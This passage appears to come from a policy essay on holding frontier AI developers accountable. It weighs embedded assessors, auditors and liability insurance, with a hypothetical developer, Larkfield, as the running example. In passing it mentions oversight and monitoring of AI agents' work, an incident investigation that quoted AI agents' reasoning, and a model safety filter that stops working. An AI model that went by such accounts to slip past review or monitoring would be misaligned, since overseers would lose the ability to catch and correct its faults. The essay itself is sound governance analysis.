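This weakens the case for oversight as an alternative to procedures, at least for work that AI agents do. Nobody can watch all of that work, so a developer that wants more oversight has to write better rules for choosing what people review, then keep checking those rules. But a few competent reviewers could fully examine the deployment team's own decisions on major releases and overrides, because Larkfield has so few of them.

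### Who chooses, pays and edits

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their assessors. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who depended on the plants they inspected for fees, METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But it does depend on developers for access. METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

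OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in the structure, emphasis and tone of that report. Its redactions limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the AI agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they can at least hold METR accountable for the claim. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary, and the assessors couldn't say what the summary left out.

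Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its assessors can't publish what they learn from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it makes a procedural failure hard to report if the only evidence is what employees remember.

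*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

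The objection about authority is the stronger one. Social ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research before the company declared that they had. But we can't observe criticisms that an assessor softened or left out, and METR's footnote suggests there may be some. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

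Someone must also act on what the assessors find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on decisions. Publishing gives an assessor some influence, since customers, regulators and employees may respond, but it works slowly. If an assessor at Larkfield found in week seven that L4's filter had stopped working, a quarterly report might appear only after L4 had reached every customer.

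Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and later to a government agency if the company still didn't deal with them. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report its progress. Larkfield could go further with a standing procedure that gives oversight more force. Whenever an assessor reported a serious fault, the chief executive would have to pause the release until the board had heard both sides.

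### Auditors or insurers

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of frontier AI auditors, who would verify developers' safety claims using confidential information and judge their practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither that level nor the third is feasible yet. So for now, a developer determined to mislead its auditors might well succeed.

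The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to related proposals in which the state would license private organisations to certify developers. These proposals have already reached several American legislatures. Under most of them, developers would select and pay their certifiers, so a certifier that applied high standards could lose business to one that didn't.

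Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. Given the results of the reform in Gujarat, this may be the most important proposal, but it is also the least developed.

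The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. Suppose L4 has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of insured damage, an expected loss of $5 million. An insurer that mistakenly puts the chance at 0.2% would charge about $1 million a year and lose $4 million a year on average, while an auditor that made the same mistake would still keep its fee.

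However, an insurer cares only about the losses it might have to pay for. If the policy covers $500 million and L4 could cause $20 billion of damage, the other $19.5 billion doesn't affect the premium. A break-in that the victim can't trace to L4 doesn't affect it either. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent the severe and hard-to-trace harms that safety frameworks mainly address.

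An insurer would also need evidence from inside Larkfield to set a premium, so it would probably send its own assessors, who would do much the same work as METR's team at Anthropic. Larkfield couldn't pick them or edit their findings, though it could still look for an insurer that asked fewer questions.
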